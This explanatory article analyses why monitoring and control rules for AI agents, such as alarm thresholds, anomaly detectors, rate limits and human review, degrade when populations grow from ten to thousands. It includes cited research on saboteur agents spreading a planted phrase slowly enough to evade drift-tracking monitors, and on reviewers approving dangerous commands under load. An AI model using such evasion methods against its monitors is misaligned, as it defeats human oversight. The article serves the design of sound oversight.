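# Why oversight rules tuned for a few AI agents fail when there are thousands

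## What is an oversight rule, and how is it tuned to a number of agents?

An oversight rule is a fixed procedure that monitors, limits, stops or approves what AI agents do. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in steps towards a goal. It plans a step, carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, takes in the result and plans again. This loop separates an agent from a single prompt to a language model, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). One design can run as many copies at once, each with its own task and context, and each running copy counts as one agent. The agents that one rule covers are its population, and N is their number.

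People who run agents need oversight rules because they cannot follow every action themselves. Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agents' activity visible enough for the responsible humans to interpret it and intervene. They point out that actions and messages multiply as the number of agents grows.

Four kinds of oversight rule matter here. An alarm threshold triggers a warning when a measured quantity passes a set value. For example, a monitor might give every command from a coding agent a suspicion score between 0 and 100 and send anything above 90 to a human reviewer. An anomaly detector flags departures from a baseline, which is a recorded pattern of normal behaviour. It might warn a company when a customer-service agent opens ten times as many files in an hour as such agents usually do. A rate limit caps how many actions or requests an agent may make in a given time, such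 as 2,000 database queries a day. A vote makes an action wait for approval from several agents. For example, five copies of a model might each check a payment, which goes out if at least three approve. The number or share of votes a decision needs, here three, is called the quorum.

### Calibration

Each of these rules contains a number someone had to choose: the 90, the tenfold, the 2,000, the three out of five. Calibrating a rule means choosing its number from data or tests at a particular number of agents and level of traffic.

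To choose a threshold for the suspicion score, an operator runs ten agents for a week, asks people to label the recorded actions as harmful or harmless, and tries different thresholds on the record. Each threshold has a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, and a detection rate, which is the share of harmful actions that it flags. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 catches more of the harmful actions but also flags more of the harmless ones, so no threshold is best on both measures. The operator has to decide how many false alarms to accept, and that depends on review capacity, the number of alarms that reviewers can examine properly in a given time.

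The alarm threshold of 90 depends on the number of agents, even though each score describes one action by one agent. The operator chose 90 because the reviewers had time in their day to check the alarms from ten agents.

### Ten agents, then ten thousand

Suppose a company starts with 10 agents, each taking 1,000 actions a day, or 10,000 in total. Later it runs 10,000 agents at the same pace, and the total rises to 10 million a day. The agents are copies of one model, they do the same kind of work as before, and nobody has changed the rules.

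AI companies already run populations of roughly this size. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the result of a search through DNA data that the company's Claude models carried out with only high-level direction from its scientists. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), citing Anthropic's preprint, gives the size of the run as 949 agent sessions in 21.5 hours, without human input. The sessions may not all have run at the same time. One agent planned and carried out each task, and a second reviewed it. The agents opened new tasks as they went, and the run produced 19 reports for humans to review.

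In a larger run two weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents settled a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, according to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once, all on one internal model, and the answer came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives the same figures and an estimate by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that the computing cost several million dollars.

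The OpenAI run also provides a rough check on the pace of 1,000 actions a day. Work on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Spread evenly over 10,000 agents and 88 hours, that is about 3.5 million tokens per agent per day, or 3,500 for each of 1,000 actions. That is enough for a fair amount of reasoning at every step, so a pace of 1,000 is plausible and perhaps low.

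Growth on this scale can be abrupt. Nearly 100 of OpenAI's agents first solved a related, easier problem in about 50 hours. The company then moved agents over from other problems, and within the same week the group that solved Navier–Stokes was about a hundred times as large. Partway through, OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model. OpenAI says it kept the same strict safeguards, including monitoring and isolation, that it uses in all evaluations of its most capable models. The announcement gives no thresholds or alarm counts, so it doesn't show how well those safeguards worked with the larger group.

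Most companies are far from running thousands of connected agents. The industry representatives Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 seldom connected agents to one another by design. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents on parts of a task. But a single rule can cover thousands of unconnected agents, for instance when a supplier monitors all its customers' agents with one threshold.

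### Four ways in which growth breaks a rule

The simplest problem is that false alarms increase with the number of agents while review capacity stays fixed. Suppose the threshold of 90 gives a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Ten agents then cause about 10 false alarms a day, and reviewers who can examine 50 a day have time to spare. With 10,000 agents, the monitor is just as accurate, but the same 0.1 per cent rate produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, 200 times what the reviewers can examine.

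Rare events become frequent in the same way. Something that happens once in a million actions happens about every hundred days among ten agents, so a week of testing will probably miss it. Among 10,000 agents, it happens ten times a day. Reading everything the agents write also becomes impractical. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages between agents in the work on Navier–Stokes, an average of more than eight a second. One person would need 7,500 hours to read them all at ten seconds each.

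Rate limits have a different weakness, because a limit on each agent does not limit the total. Suppose each agent may send 2,000 queries a day to a shared database that can handle 100,000 a day. Ten agents can send at most 20,000, so they cannot overload it. Ten thousand agents overload it if they send eleven queries each, and a log of violations would be empty because every agent is far below its own limit.

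Then there is correlation, the degree to which agents err or act alike, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). A correlation too weak to notice among ten agents can dominate among thousands, and it takes a little algebra to see why. Let p be the chance that an agent makes a certain mistake on a given day, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. The number of agents that make the mistake that day is Np on average, and its variance, the usual measure of how widely it swings around the average, is

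Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Without correlation, the square bracket equals 1. If ρ is 0.01, a very small value chosen for illustration, the bracket is 1.09 for ten agents and about 101 for 10,000. The standard deviation (the typical swing) is the square root of the variance, so correlation makes it about 4 per cent larger for ten agents and about ten times as large for 10,000.

Suppose p is 1 per cent and errors follow the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for errors of this kind. Two or more of the ten correlated agents would then make the mistake on the same day about three times a year, compared with once or twice for independent agents. A year's records would not be enough to tell the two cases apart. In the population of 10,000, independent agents would make about 100 mistakes a day, and hardly ever fewer than 70 or more than 130. Correlated agents would also average 100,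 but would make more than 300 on about one day in twenty. An operator who assumed independence and set an alarm at 150 would expect it never to go off, but with correlated agents it would go off on more than a fifth of all days.

Copies of one model can be correlated because they share a specification. Reid and colleagues note that one flaw in it can repeat identically across a whole population, which has no parallel among workers who think independently. Agents that look different from outside can also be correlated. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents with similar strategies can destabilise a system by acting on the same signal at the same moment. They warn that this might get much worse if a few frontier models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly diverse agents.

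Finally, agents react to the rule and to one another. For example, a service might turn away requests above its limit and tell each agent to try again in a minute. If it turns away three agents, their retries add little to the ordinary traffic. If it turns away three thousand, they all retry together a minute later, and the rule has helped to cause the next overload.

Research on learning algorithms has found more general versions of this. In Q-learning, a simple method, a program learns from rewards which action to take. Hammond and colleagues note that a single agent using it reliably settles on the best course of action under modest conditions, but several agents using it with one another can cycle without ever settling. They also describe auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, which is meant to make honest bidding the best policy. When automated bidders take part, their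 adjustments to one another can be unstable, and the bidding stops being honest. In some learning systems that theorists have studied, chaotic behaviour (unpredictable and highly sensitive to small differences at the start) becomes the norm as the number of agents rises.

This point has less support than the arithmetic about alarms and limits. Most of the work Hammond and colleagues review is about small, abstract games with simple algorithms, and in 2025 they knew of no case of chaos in frontier AI systems.

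Recalibrating for the larger number largely works for alarm counts and summed limits. An operator who knows that N is going to 10,000 can do the multiplication beforehand and then hire reviewers, tighten the threshold or cap the total. Correlation and reactions are harder to calibrate for, because the operator would have to measure them first, and ten agents may show no trace of either.

### Where the question comes from

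Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discuss what they call destabilising dynamics. They treat a group of agents as a dynamical system, which is a set of equations for how certain quantities change over time. If the agents learn, these quantities include their strategies. Early theoretical work has found that such a system becomes more predictable when its designers build in something that stays constant while the agents learn, much as energy stays constant in a frictionless machine. Hammond and colleagues consider it an open question how these ways of stabilising agents scale to larger systems and more agents.

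They suggest that existing results from three fields might help. Machine learning theory covers, among other things, when a learning algorithm converges. Adaptive mechanism design studies rules that adjust their own prices, limits or rewards in response to observed behaviour. Mean-field game theory simplifies the analysis of very large populations by modelling each player as responding to the average of all the others instead of to each one.

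Hammond and colleagues propose that regulators could require a circuit breaker, a rule that makes systems pause their interactions or return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses certain thresholds. Trading stopped briefly in a similar way during the 2010 flash crash, a sudden plunge in US share prices. For the most important systems, Hammond and colleagues also consider controlling whether models update at the same time, keeping learning updates small and infrequent, and limiting how many agents may interact, either directly or with something like a congestion charge.

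Limiting the number of agents keeps the population within the range the rules were calibrated for, but it gives up the benefits of having more agents. A circuit breaker lets the population grow, but it has its own threshold, and there is no particular reason to expect a threshold set by watching ten agents to suit 10,000.

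## Why do alarms overwhelm reviewers as agents multiply?

At the false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 used above, growing from 10 agents to 10,000 raises false alarms from 10 a day to 10,000. If one action in a million is harmful, the 10 agents take one harmful action every 100 days, and the 10,000 agents take 10 a day.

If the monitor flags 82 per cent of harmful actions, reviewers of the large population receive about eight true alarms a day among 10,000 false ones. Reviewers of the small population receive one true alarm roughly every four months, along with about 1,200 false ones. About 0.08 per cent of alarms are real in both cases, because true and false alarms increase at the same rate, but the large population gives reviewers far more to check. One person can spend half an hour on each of the small population's ten alarms a day. A team that can examine 50 of the large population's 10,000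 daily alarms, in the order they arrive, will examine a true one about every 24 days, and about 200 true alarms will arrive in that time.

### The base-rate argument

This reasoning comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied it to software that searches a computer's logs for signs of a break-in. The base rate is how common the thing being looked for is, and the fallacy is to ignore it when judging an alarm. The paper's first example is a medical test that is 99 per cent accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill test positive, but so do 9,999 of the healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

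Let b be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

share of alarms that are real = bD / [bD + (1 − b)F].

N does not appear in the formula, which is why the share stays at 0.08 per cent in both populations.

Axelsson imagined a small office network with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. The network logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of alarms are real even if the detector catches every intrusion. Cutting the rate to 1 in 100,000 raises that share to 66 per cent. If the detector then catches only 70 per cent of intrusions, the share is still 58 per cent, so false positives affect the officer's trust in the alarm much more than missed intrusions do.

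Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate. Studies of operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most would lose faith in a device whose alarms were false half the time. By that standard, the monitor for ten agents was already poor, but its operator could tolerate it because ten alarms a day take little time.

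Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would log more harmless activity, while intrusions would probably not increase as quickly. Whether this applies to AI agents depends on where the harm comes from. If harmful actions are the agents' own mistakes, they increase in proportion to the number of agents, so the base rate stays the same. But the base rate falls as the population grows if the harmful actions come from a fixed number of outside attackers. If harmful actions had stayed at one every hundred days while the population grew a thousandfold, only about one alarm in 1.2 million would be real.

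In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe security analysts who still face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. Srikumar and Nguyen expect the people who review alarms from AI agents to have the same problem.

### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the alarm threshold reduces the number of alarms, but the monitor then misses more harmful actions. To estimate how many more, suppose its suspicion scores for harmless actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Scores for harmful actions follow the same curve, shifted up by 4 standard deviations. This is a good monitor, since the two curves barely overlap.

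A threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average flags 1 harmless action in 1,000 and about 82 per cent of harmful ones. For 10,000 agents to cause no more false alarms than ten agents did, the false positive rate has to fall to one in a million, which puts the threshold at 4.75. That is higher than the average score of a harmful action, so the monitor now misses most of them. For 10 million actions a day, ten of them harmful, the options are:

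| False alarms a day | Threshold | Detection rate | Harmful actions missed a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.09 | 82% | 1.8 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 3.72 | 61% | 3.9 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 4.26 | 40% | 6.0 | 4% |
| 10 | 4.75 | 23% | 7.7 | 18% |

In the last row, almost one alarm in five is real, so reviewers have good reason to take each one seriously. But nearly eight harmful actions a day trigger no alarm, compared with about one every 18 months with ten agents and the original threshold.

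A team that can examine 50 alarms a day could set the threshold at about 4.42 and catch 34 per cent of harmful actions. Ten times as many reviewers would raise that to only 54 per cent. A better monitor would help more. To keep false alarms at ten a day and still catch 82 per cent of harmful actions, it would have to separate harmful from harmless scores by about 5.7 standard deviations instead of 4.

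The bell curve is an optimistic assumption, because it makes extreme scores very rare. Real agents do many legitimate things that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of temporary files. If these cases give the harmless scores a fatter tail, the threshold has to move further to remove the same number of false alarms, and the detection rate drops more.

### How people review under load

So far the reviewers have been perfect up to 50 alarms a day. Reid and colleagues call it oversight saturation when agents act faster than people can review. Automation bias leads reviewers to trust automated outputs too much and stop forming their own view of the task. Decision fatigue leads them to approve by reflex after many requests. Over time they may also lose the skills they need to judge the work. All of this can happen long before any harm gets through, so an absence of incidents is weak evidence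 that review is working well.

The best measurement comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has traditionally asked the user's permission before it runs a command. A permission prompt is like an alarm with a very low threshold. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

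The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may well be more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. Still, Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, while they reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. A high approval rate is expected because most prompts are harmless, but the contrast suggests that people can scrutinise an agent's work when they are asked rarely and about something they can understand.

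A slower change shows up in code review. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent from reviewers' first reviews to their latest. The median wait for submissions also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which could mean that a backlog was building up. The agents' code may simply have improved, since their makers updated them during those months and the study had no direct measure of code quality. But habit is plausibly part of the explanation, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most, and approvals of human-written code in the same projects went down over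 the same period.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a short set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

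If reviewers tire, sending them more alarms can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 50 reviews, 39 per cent of dangerous actions got through when the reviewer checked every action, but only 22 per cent did when it checked 72 per cent of all actions. Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for real reviewers.

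If the same curve holds for the 10,000 agents, a team with a capacity of 50 alarms a day that clicks through all 10,000 works at the 20 per cent floor almost all the time and catches about 17 per cent of harmful actions. If it raises the threshold until only 50 alarms arrive each day, it catches 34 per cent. On these assumptions, the team does best at about 60 alarms a day, just above its capacity, and still misses almost two in three harmful actions.

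### Slowing agents, sorting actions and testing reviewers

Reid and colleagues propose a limit on how much each reviewer has to handle in a given period. When the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. This protects the quality of review, but used alone it drastically reduces how much the agents can do. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a capacity of 50 alarms a day covers 50,000 actions. With 10,000 agents, each can take five actions a day instead of 1,000.

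Sorting actions by risk makes the limit workable. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends matching how closely an agent is monitored to the stakes of its actions, whether they can be undone, and what its design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools. Reid and colleagues would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and reserve human review for actions that are, for example, high-impact, irreversible or unlike anything seen before.

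If 1 per cent of the actions belong in the high-risk group, those 100,000 actions a day cause 100 false alarms at the original threshold, twice what the team can examine. The operator has two options that are far better than treating all actions alike. It could halve the pace of the high-risk actions without slowing the other 99 per cent, or it could raise the threshold for the high-risk group to 3.29, which cuts the false alarms to 50 and still catches 76 per cent of the group's harmful actions.

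Sorting actions by risk only works if the serious harm is in the high-risk group, and people can disagree about what belongs there. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer marked 87 as safe and the cautious one marked 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that, but an operator has to settle such disagreements before sorting the actions. A harmful action placed in the low-risk group gets no human review.

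Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers still notice problems by slipping known faults into the stream of approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment was in effect such a test. Ordinary records can't show what share of faults reviewers catch, because nobody knows which of the approved actions were harmful.

A useful estimate of the catch rate requires many seeded faults. With 100, the measured rate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. A team that examines 50 alarms a day, two of them seeded, needs 50 days to collect 100 results, and reviewers can become careless much sooner. Seeding might also help keep reviewers alert, since one alarm in 25 would contain something to find, but that is a guess. A low catch rate is only useful to know if the operator acts to reduce the reviewers' load.

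### What layered monitoring costs

Another approach is to put more machines between the agents and the reviewers. A cheap monitor checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate and more expensive one. Many false positives are tolerable from the first monitor, because each one only requires a second check by a machine.

Anthropic has published how much compute this takes for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. An improved version, which read questions and answers together, needed 50 per cent more compute for screening. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes how layering then reduced this. A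 classifier that used about a third as much compute as the main one screened all the traffic first and passed on about a tenth of it. Together, the two used 1/3 + 1/10, or 43 per cent, of the compute needed to run the main classifier on everything. Newer models and more efficient software also helped, and altogether the compute used for screening fell by a factor of 5.4.

The first stage used about 77 per cent of the remaining computation. The researchers replaced it with a linear probe, a simple calculation on internal values that the model already produces as it writes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that such probes perform about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the model being watched, with almost no extra computation. With a probe as the first stage, only 5.5 per cent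 of conversations went on to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05 per cent of production queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

That figure is for chat on a narrow range of forbidden subjects. Monitoring everything an agent does with its tools may cost much more. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by its Astra model outside the company for signs of misalignment, and that OpenAI calls the computing cost significant. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring could cost about as much as the agents themselves. The computing cost of monitoring still grows in proportion to the number of agents, so an operator who can pay for 10,000 agents can probably pay to monitor them too.

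Adding layers of review does not remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed harm. In Claude Code's auto mode, a two-stage classifier takes over most of the user's approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the first stage, a quick yes-or-no filter, flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of harmful ones. The second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. Together, they wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but missed 17 per cent of harmful ones, because the second stage cleared some harmful actions and could not catch those the first had missed. Anthropic had only 52 real harmful actions to test on, so the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

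### Why escalations still reach people

If monitors can multiply along with the agents, human review capacity may matter much less for routine decisions. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer. Human testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it let through, so putting tired people behind the classifier would have added very little.

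But a monitor has to handle the actions it flags. The chat classifiers refuse, and no reviewer has to look at a refusal. Auto mode blocks the action, tells the agent, and leaves it to find a safer way. If a session reaches three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

How often that happens depends on whether the blocks cluster. Suppose the classifier checks all 10 million actions of the large population and wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of them, or 40,000 a day. (In Claude Code many simple actions skip the check, so the real number would be lower.) If the blocks are independent, three in a row occur less than once a day, and a session of 1,000 actions almost never reaches 20 blocks. But a blocked agent will often try something similar. If each retry has a 30 per cent chance of being blocked too, about 3,600 runs of three occur every day. Tests with ten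 agents would show three or four such runs a day, which looks manageable.

Each Claude Code user is responsible for their own sessions, so the number of reviewers can grow with the number of agents. In a company with one central review team, that team would receive all 3,600 cases a day. These cases are also likely to be harder to judge than ordinary alarms, because the monitor and the agent have already failed to resolve them. The team never sees the harmful actions that the monitor approves, which is most serious where the monitor and agents share blind spots. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. With no user present, Claude Code ends the process instead of asking, which at this rate would mean about 3,600 abandoned tasks a day.

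## Why do anomaly detectors misread a large population?

An anomaly detector doesn't need a definition of harmful behaviour. It needs a baseline and a rule for how far from the baseline is too far. Suppose a company records how many files a customer-service agent opens each hour, and finds an average of 40 with a standard deviation of 10. The detector turns each new count into a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the count and the average:

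z = (new value − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation.

A three-sigma detector flags any count more than three standard deviations (sigmas, or σ) above the average. An hour with 75 files has a z-score of 3.5, so the detector flags it. If the counts follow a normal distribution, an agent behaving as usual sets off this detector in 0.135 per cent of hours.

The same method works for a whole population. Every hour, the detector averages the counts of all the agents and compares the result with its usual value. This average varies less than a single agent's count because high counts partly cancel low ones. If the counts of N agents vary independently, the standard deviation of their average, called the standard error, is σ/√N. In this example, the standard error is 3.2 files for 10 agents and 0.1 files for 10,000.

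### One agent or the average of all

Suppose an update to the model makes all 10,000 agents open 45 files an hour instead of 40, a shift of half a standard deviation. A three-sigma detector on each agent barely responds, flagging 0.62 per cent of hours instead of 0.14 per cent. An agent that used to cause a false alarm about once a month now causes one about once a week. But if the agents are independent, the population average moves by 50 standard errors. With ten agents, it would move by only 1.6, so a three-sigma alarm on the average would usually miss the change.

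A single bad agent, by contrast, is harder to detect from the average when the population is large. If one agent starts opening 240 files an hour, its own detector flags it at once. That agent also raises the average by 20 files in a population of ten, which is more than six standard errors, but by only 0.02 files in a population of 10,000, a fifth of a standard error. An operator who tests an alarm for changes in the average on ten agents could conclude that it catches individual offenders, but among 10,000, one agent would have to open 3,000 extra files an hour to set it off.

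Operators of large populations therefore need both kinds of detector. They can also get some of the benefit of averaging by counting individual flags. In the first example, the number of flags per hour rises from about 14 to 62, far more than chance would explain if the agents are independent. Reviewers, who are already overloaded, could easily miss this increase if they look at each flag separately.

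Dividing monitoring among teams can also hide a shared change. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company with 45 customer-service agents in three groups of 15. A separate team monitors each group and investigates any change of more than 2 standard deviations from normal. One group starts passing more cases to senior colleagues, 1.3 standard deviations above its baseline, and its team reports normal operations. If all three groups shifted by 1.3 in the same direction, no team would raise an alarm. But a combined check would give a z-score of 1.3 × √3, or about 2.25, which is above the threshold, assuming the groups vary independently.

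### What correlation does to the average

The agents' file counts, like their mistakes, are unlikely to be independent, because a busy Monday or a slow database affects all of them at once. If ρ is again the correlation between any two agents, the variance of the sum of N counts is made up of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

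As N grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero but ρ stays the same. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the average never falls below a tenth of σ (one file an hour), however many agents there are.

Suppose the operator assumes independence and sets an alarm at three standard errors on either side of the usual average. The operator expects a false alarm in 0.27 per cent of checks. With a correlation of 0.01, the actual rates are:

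| Agents | Standard deviation of the average, assuming independence (files) | Actual standard deviation (files) | Checks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 76.5% |

With 10,000 agents, the alarm goes off in about three hours out of four although nothing is wrong.

As with mistakes, a short test with ten agents would probably not have revealed the correlation. The operator would need about six weeks of hourly checks to distinguish its effect on the variance from chance.

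Once the large population is running, the operator can measure how much the average varies instead of calculating it from single agents. This stops the false alarms but makes the detector less sensitive, because the alarm threshold must be 3 files from the usual average instead of 0.3. The five-file shift is still easy to detect, at 5 standard deviations instead of 50, but a one-file shift across the whole population no longer stands out. Adding agents doesn't help much, because the average of 10,000 agents with a correlation of 0.01 is only about as precise as that of 99 independent agents. Since different language models often make the same mistakes, the real correlation between copies of one model could be much higher than 0.01.

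### Baseline drift

Normal behaviour changes as agents get new tools, tasks and memories. A detector with a fixed baseline flags these legitimate changes, so an operator may retrain it regularly on recent traffic. Retraining risks baseline drift, in which the detector learns to treat a slow, harmful change as normal.

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, tracks one number over time and raises an alarm when it leaves a band around its average. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tested a fixed band and a regularly recalculated one on a group of five agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The number summarised how the whole group answered 50 questions. The agents learned answers from one another, and the correct answers to ten of the questions kept changing. The band fixed early in the run gave repeated false alarms as the agents learned, while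 the band recalculated from the latest 200 steps moved with the group and gave few.

The researchers then had one agent sabotage the others by answering with a planted phrase, eventually 75 per cent of the time. The chart with the moving band clearly detected the sabotage when it built up over 10 steps, but when it built up over 800, the band mostly moved along with it. The other agents' accuracy fell more slowly in the 800-step case but settled at a lower level.

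Even a sudden change is visible only for a limited time. The detector calculates its baseline from a window of recent data, so the baseline moves toward the new level as newer data fill the window. The gap between them has halved when the window is half full of new data. Once the window contains only data from after the change, alarms are no more frequent than they were before it.

A steady drift may never trigger an alarm. Suppose the population average rises by the same amount every day, with no random variation, and the detector uses the last 30 days as its baseline. Today's value is 15.5 daily steps above the window's average, and the standard deviation within the window is 8.8 steps. The z-score is therefore 1.76, whether the daily step is one file or a hundred, so a three-sigma alarm won't go off however long the drift continues. A larger population doesn't solve this, because it only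 reduces random variation, and this example has none.

An operator could catch the steady drift by keeping an old baseline alongside the moving one, but someone would then have to work out which alarms came from legitimate learning. Another option is a chart that adds up small deviations over time. Helm and colleagues show that this has the same weakness if its baseline comes from recent data, although an attacker would need a different schedule to evade it. They prove, under several simplifying assumptions, that enough saboteurs acting slowly enough can shift a group by a certain amount without noticeably raising the alarm rate. They also conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and catch every slow attack.

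*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) uses both kinds of baseline for a detector that reads the internal activity of the agents' models. If agents work in synchronised rounds, the detector can update its baseline with data from agents it classified as normal in the previous round. If it misses a compromised agent, that agent's data enters the baseline, so the detector gives weight to older data to limit the damage. If agents work at their own pace, the detector uses a fixed baseline from early, harmless runs.

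To study larger populations, Helm and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 agents, with a simple program in place of the language model. In one set of 30 runs, 100 saboteurs slowly spread a planted phrase among 100,000 agents, each in contact with about 1,000 others. The phrase reached 57 per cent of the other agents, but the chart raised alarms at only 0.65 times the rate in matching runs without saboteurs. Such ratios are imprecise because alarms were rare in many of these simulations. Still, the chart gave no useful warning, even though the researchers had made sure that the fixed panel of 100 agents it sampled included a saboteur.

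An attack can also reach a smaller share of a larger population. With ten saboteurs and about nine contacts per agent, the phrase reached every agent in a population of 100 but only 1 per cent of agents in a population of 100,000. The share of saboteurs and the density of contacts mattered more than the size of the population. A larger population offers little protection if the agents are copies of one model, because a flaw in the model would affect the same share of them at any size.

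### AgentCity's fixed thresholds

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a system for governing agents that have different owners and work for one another. The agents write their working rules as programs on a public blockchain, and humans judge disputes. A monitor with fixed thresholds freezes an agent for human review if the agent makes more than 40 tool calls on a task, if a task involves more than 120 messages between agents, or if the agent's output deviates from its baseline by more than two standard deviations.

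This last check compares each new output with those from the agent's own previous 20 completed tasks. An embedding model converts each output into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. The monitor measures how far the new output's list is from the average of the previous 20. It freezes the agent only if a second embedding model, from another company, also finds a deviation.

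Ruan and Zhang give an expected false positive rate of 2.28 per cent, the share of a normal distribution more than two standard deviations above its average. At that rate, a monitor that scores 1,000 harmless agents once each would wrongly freeze about 23 of them. With ten agents, it would wrongly freeze one about every four rounds of scoring. Requiring two scorers to agree reduces these numbers. If the scorers erred independently, the monitor would wrongly freeze one of the 1,000 agents about every two rounds. But both score the same text, and if their scores had a correlation of 0.8, it would wrongly freeze about ten every round.

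The true rate could be higher, because 20 tasks give only a rough estimate of what is normal for an agent. A standard correction for small samples, which Helm and colleagues also use, raises the rate for one scorer from 2.28 to about 3.3 per cent. For a new agent with five completed tasks, the minimum for this check, the rate is about 7 per cent. The scores may also not follow a normal distribution, because a distance can't be negative. Ruan and Zhang plan to test whether they do and, if not, to set the threshold from the scores they observe.

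In the basic design, three freezes within 20 minutes stop a whole mission, the larger job the tasks belong to. Suppose one scorer checks each agent once in that time. With ten harmless agents, wrongful freezes would stop the mission in about one of every 800 such periods. With 1,000 agents on a single mission, they would stop it in practically every period. Ruan and Zhang use much smaller missions as examples, with about eight tasks. They also suggest allowing more freezes for agents with a good reputation and letting human adjudicators remove false alarms from the count.

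Ruan and Zhang based the other two limits on pilot missions. In 99 per cent of legitimate tasks, agents made at most 32 tool calls and exchanged at most 94 messages, and Ruan and Zhang added a margin of roughly a quarter to each. The message limit could become too low simply because there are more agents to talk to. An agent that asks ten others for a price and gets ten replies has used 20 messages. If it asks 61 others and all reply, it exceeds the limit while doing the same legitimate job.

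Human adjudicators can set the deviation threshold between 1 and 5 standard deviations, tool calls between 5 and 200, and messages between 10 and 500. Raising the deviation threshold to 3 would reduce the 23 wrongful freezes to between one and two, but the detector would miss more real deviations. Ruan and Zhang call the defaults provisional. They plan tests with 50 to 1,000 agents but report no results, so there is no evidence yet on how these values work in a large population.

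### Detectors that watch groups and networks

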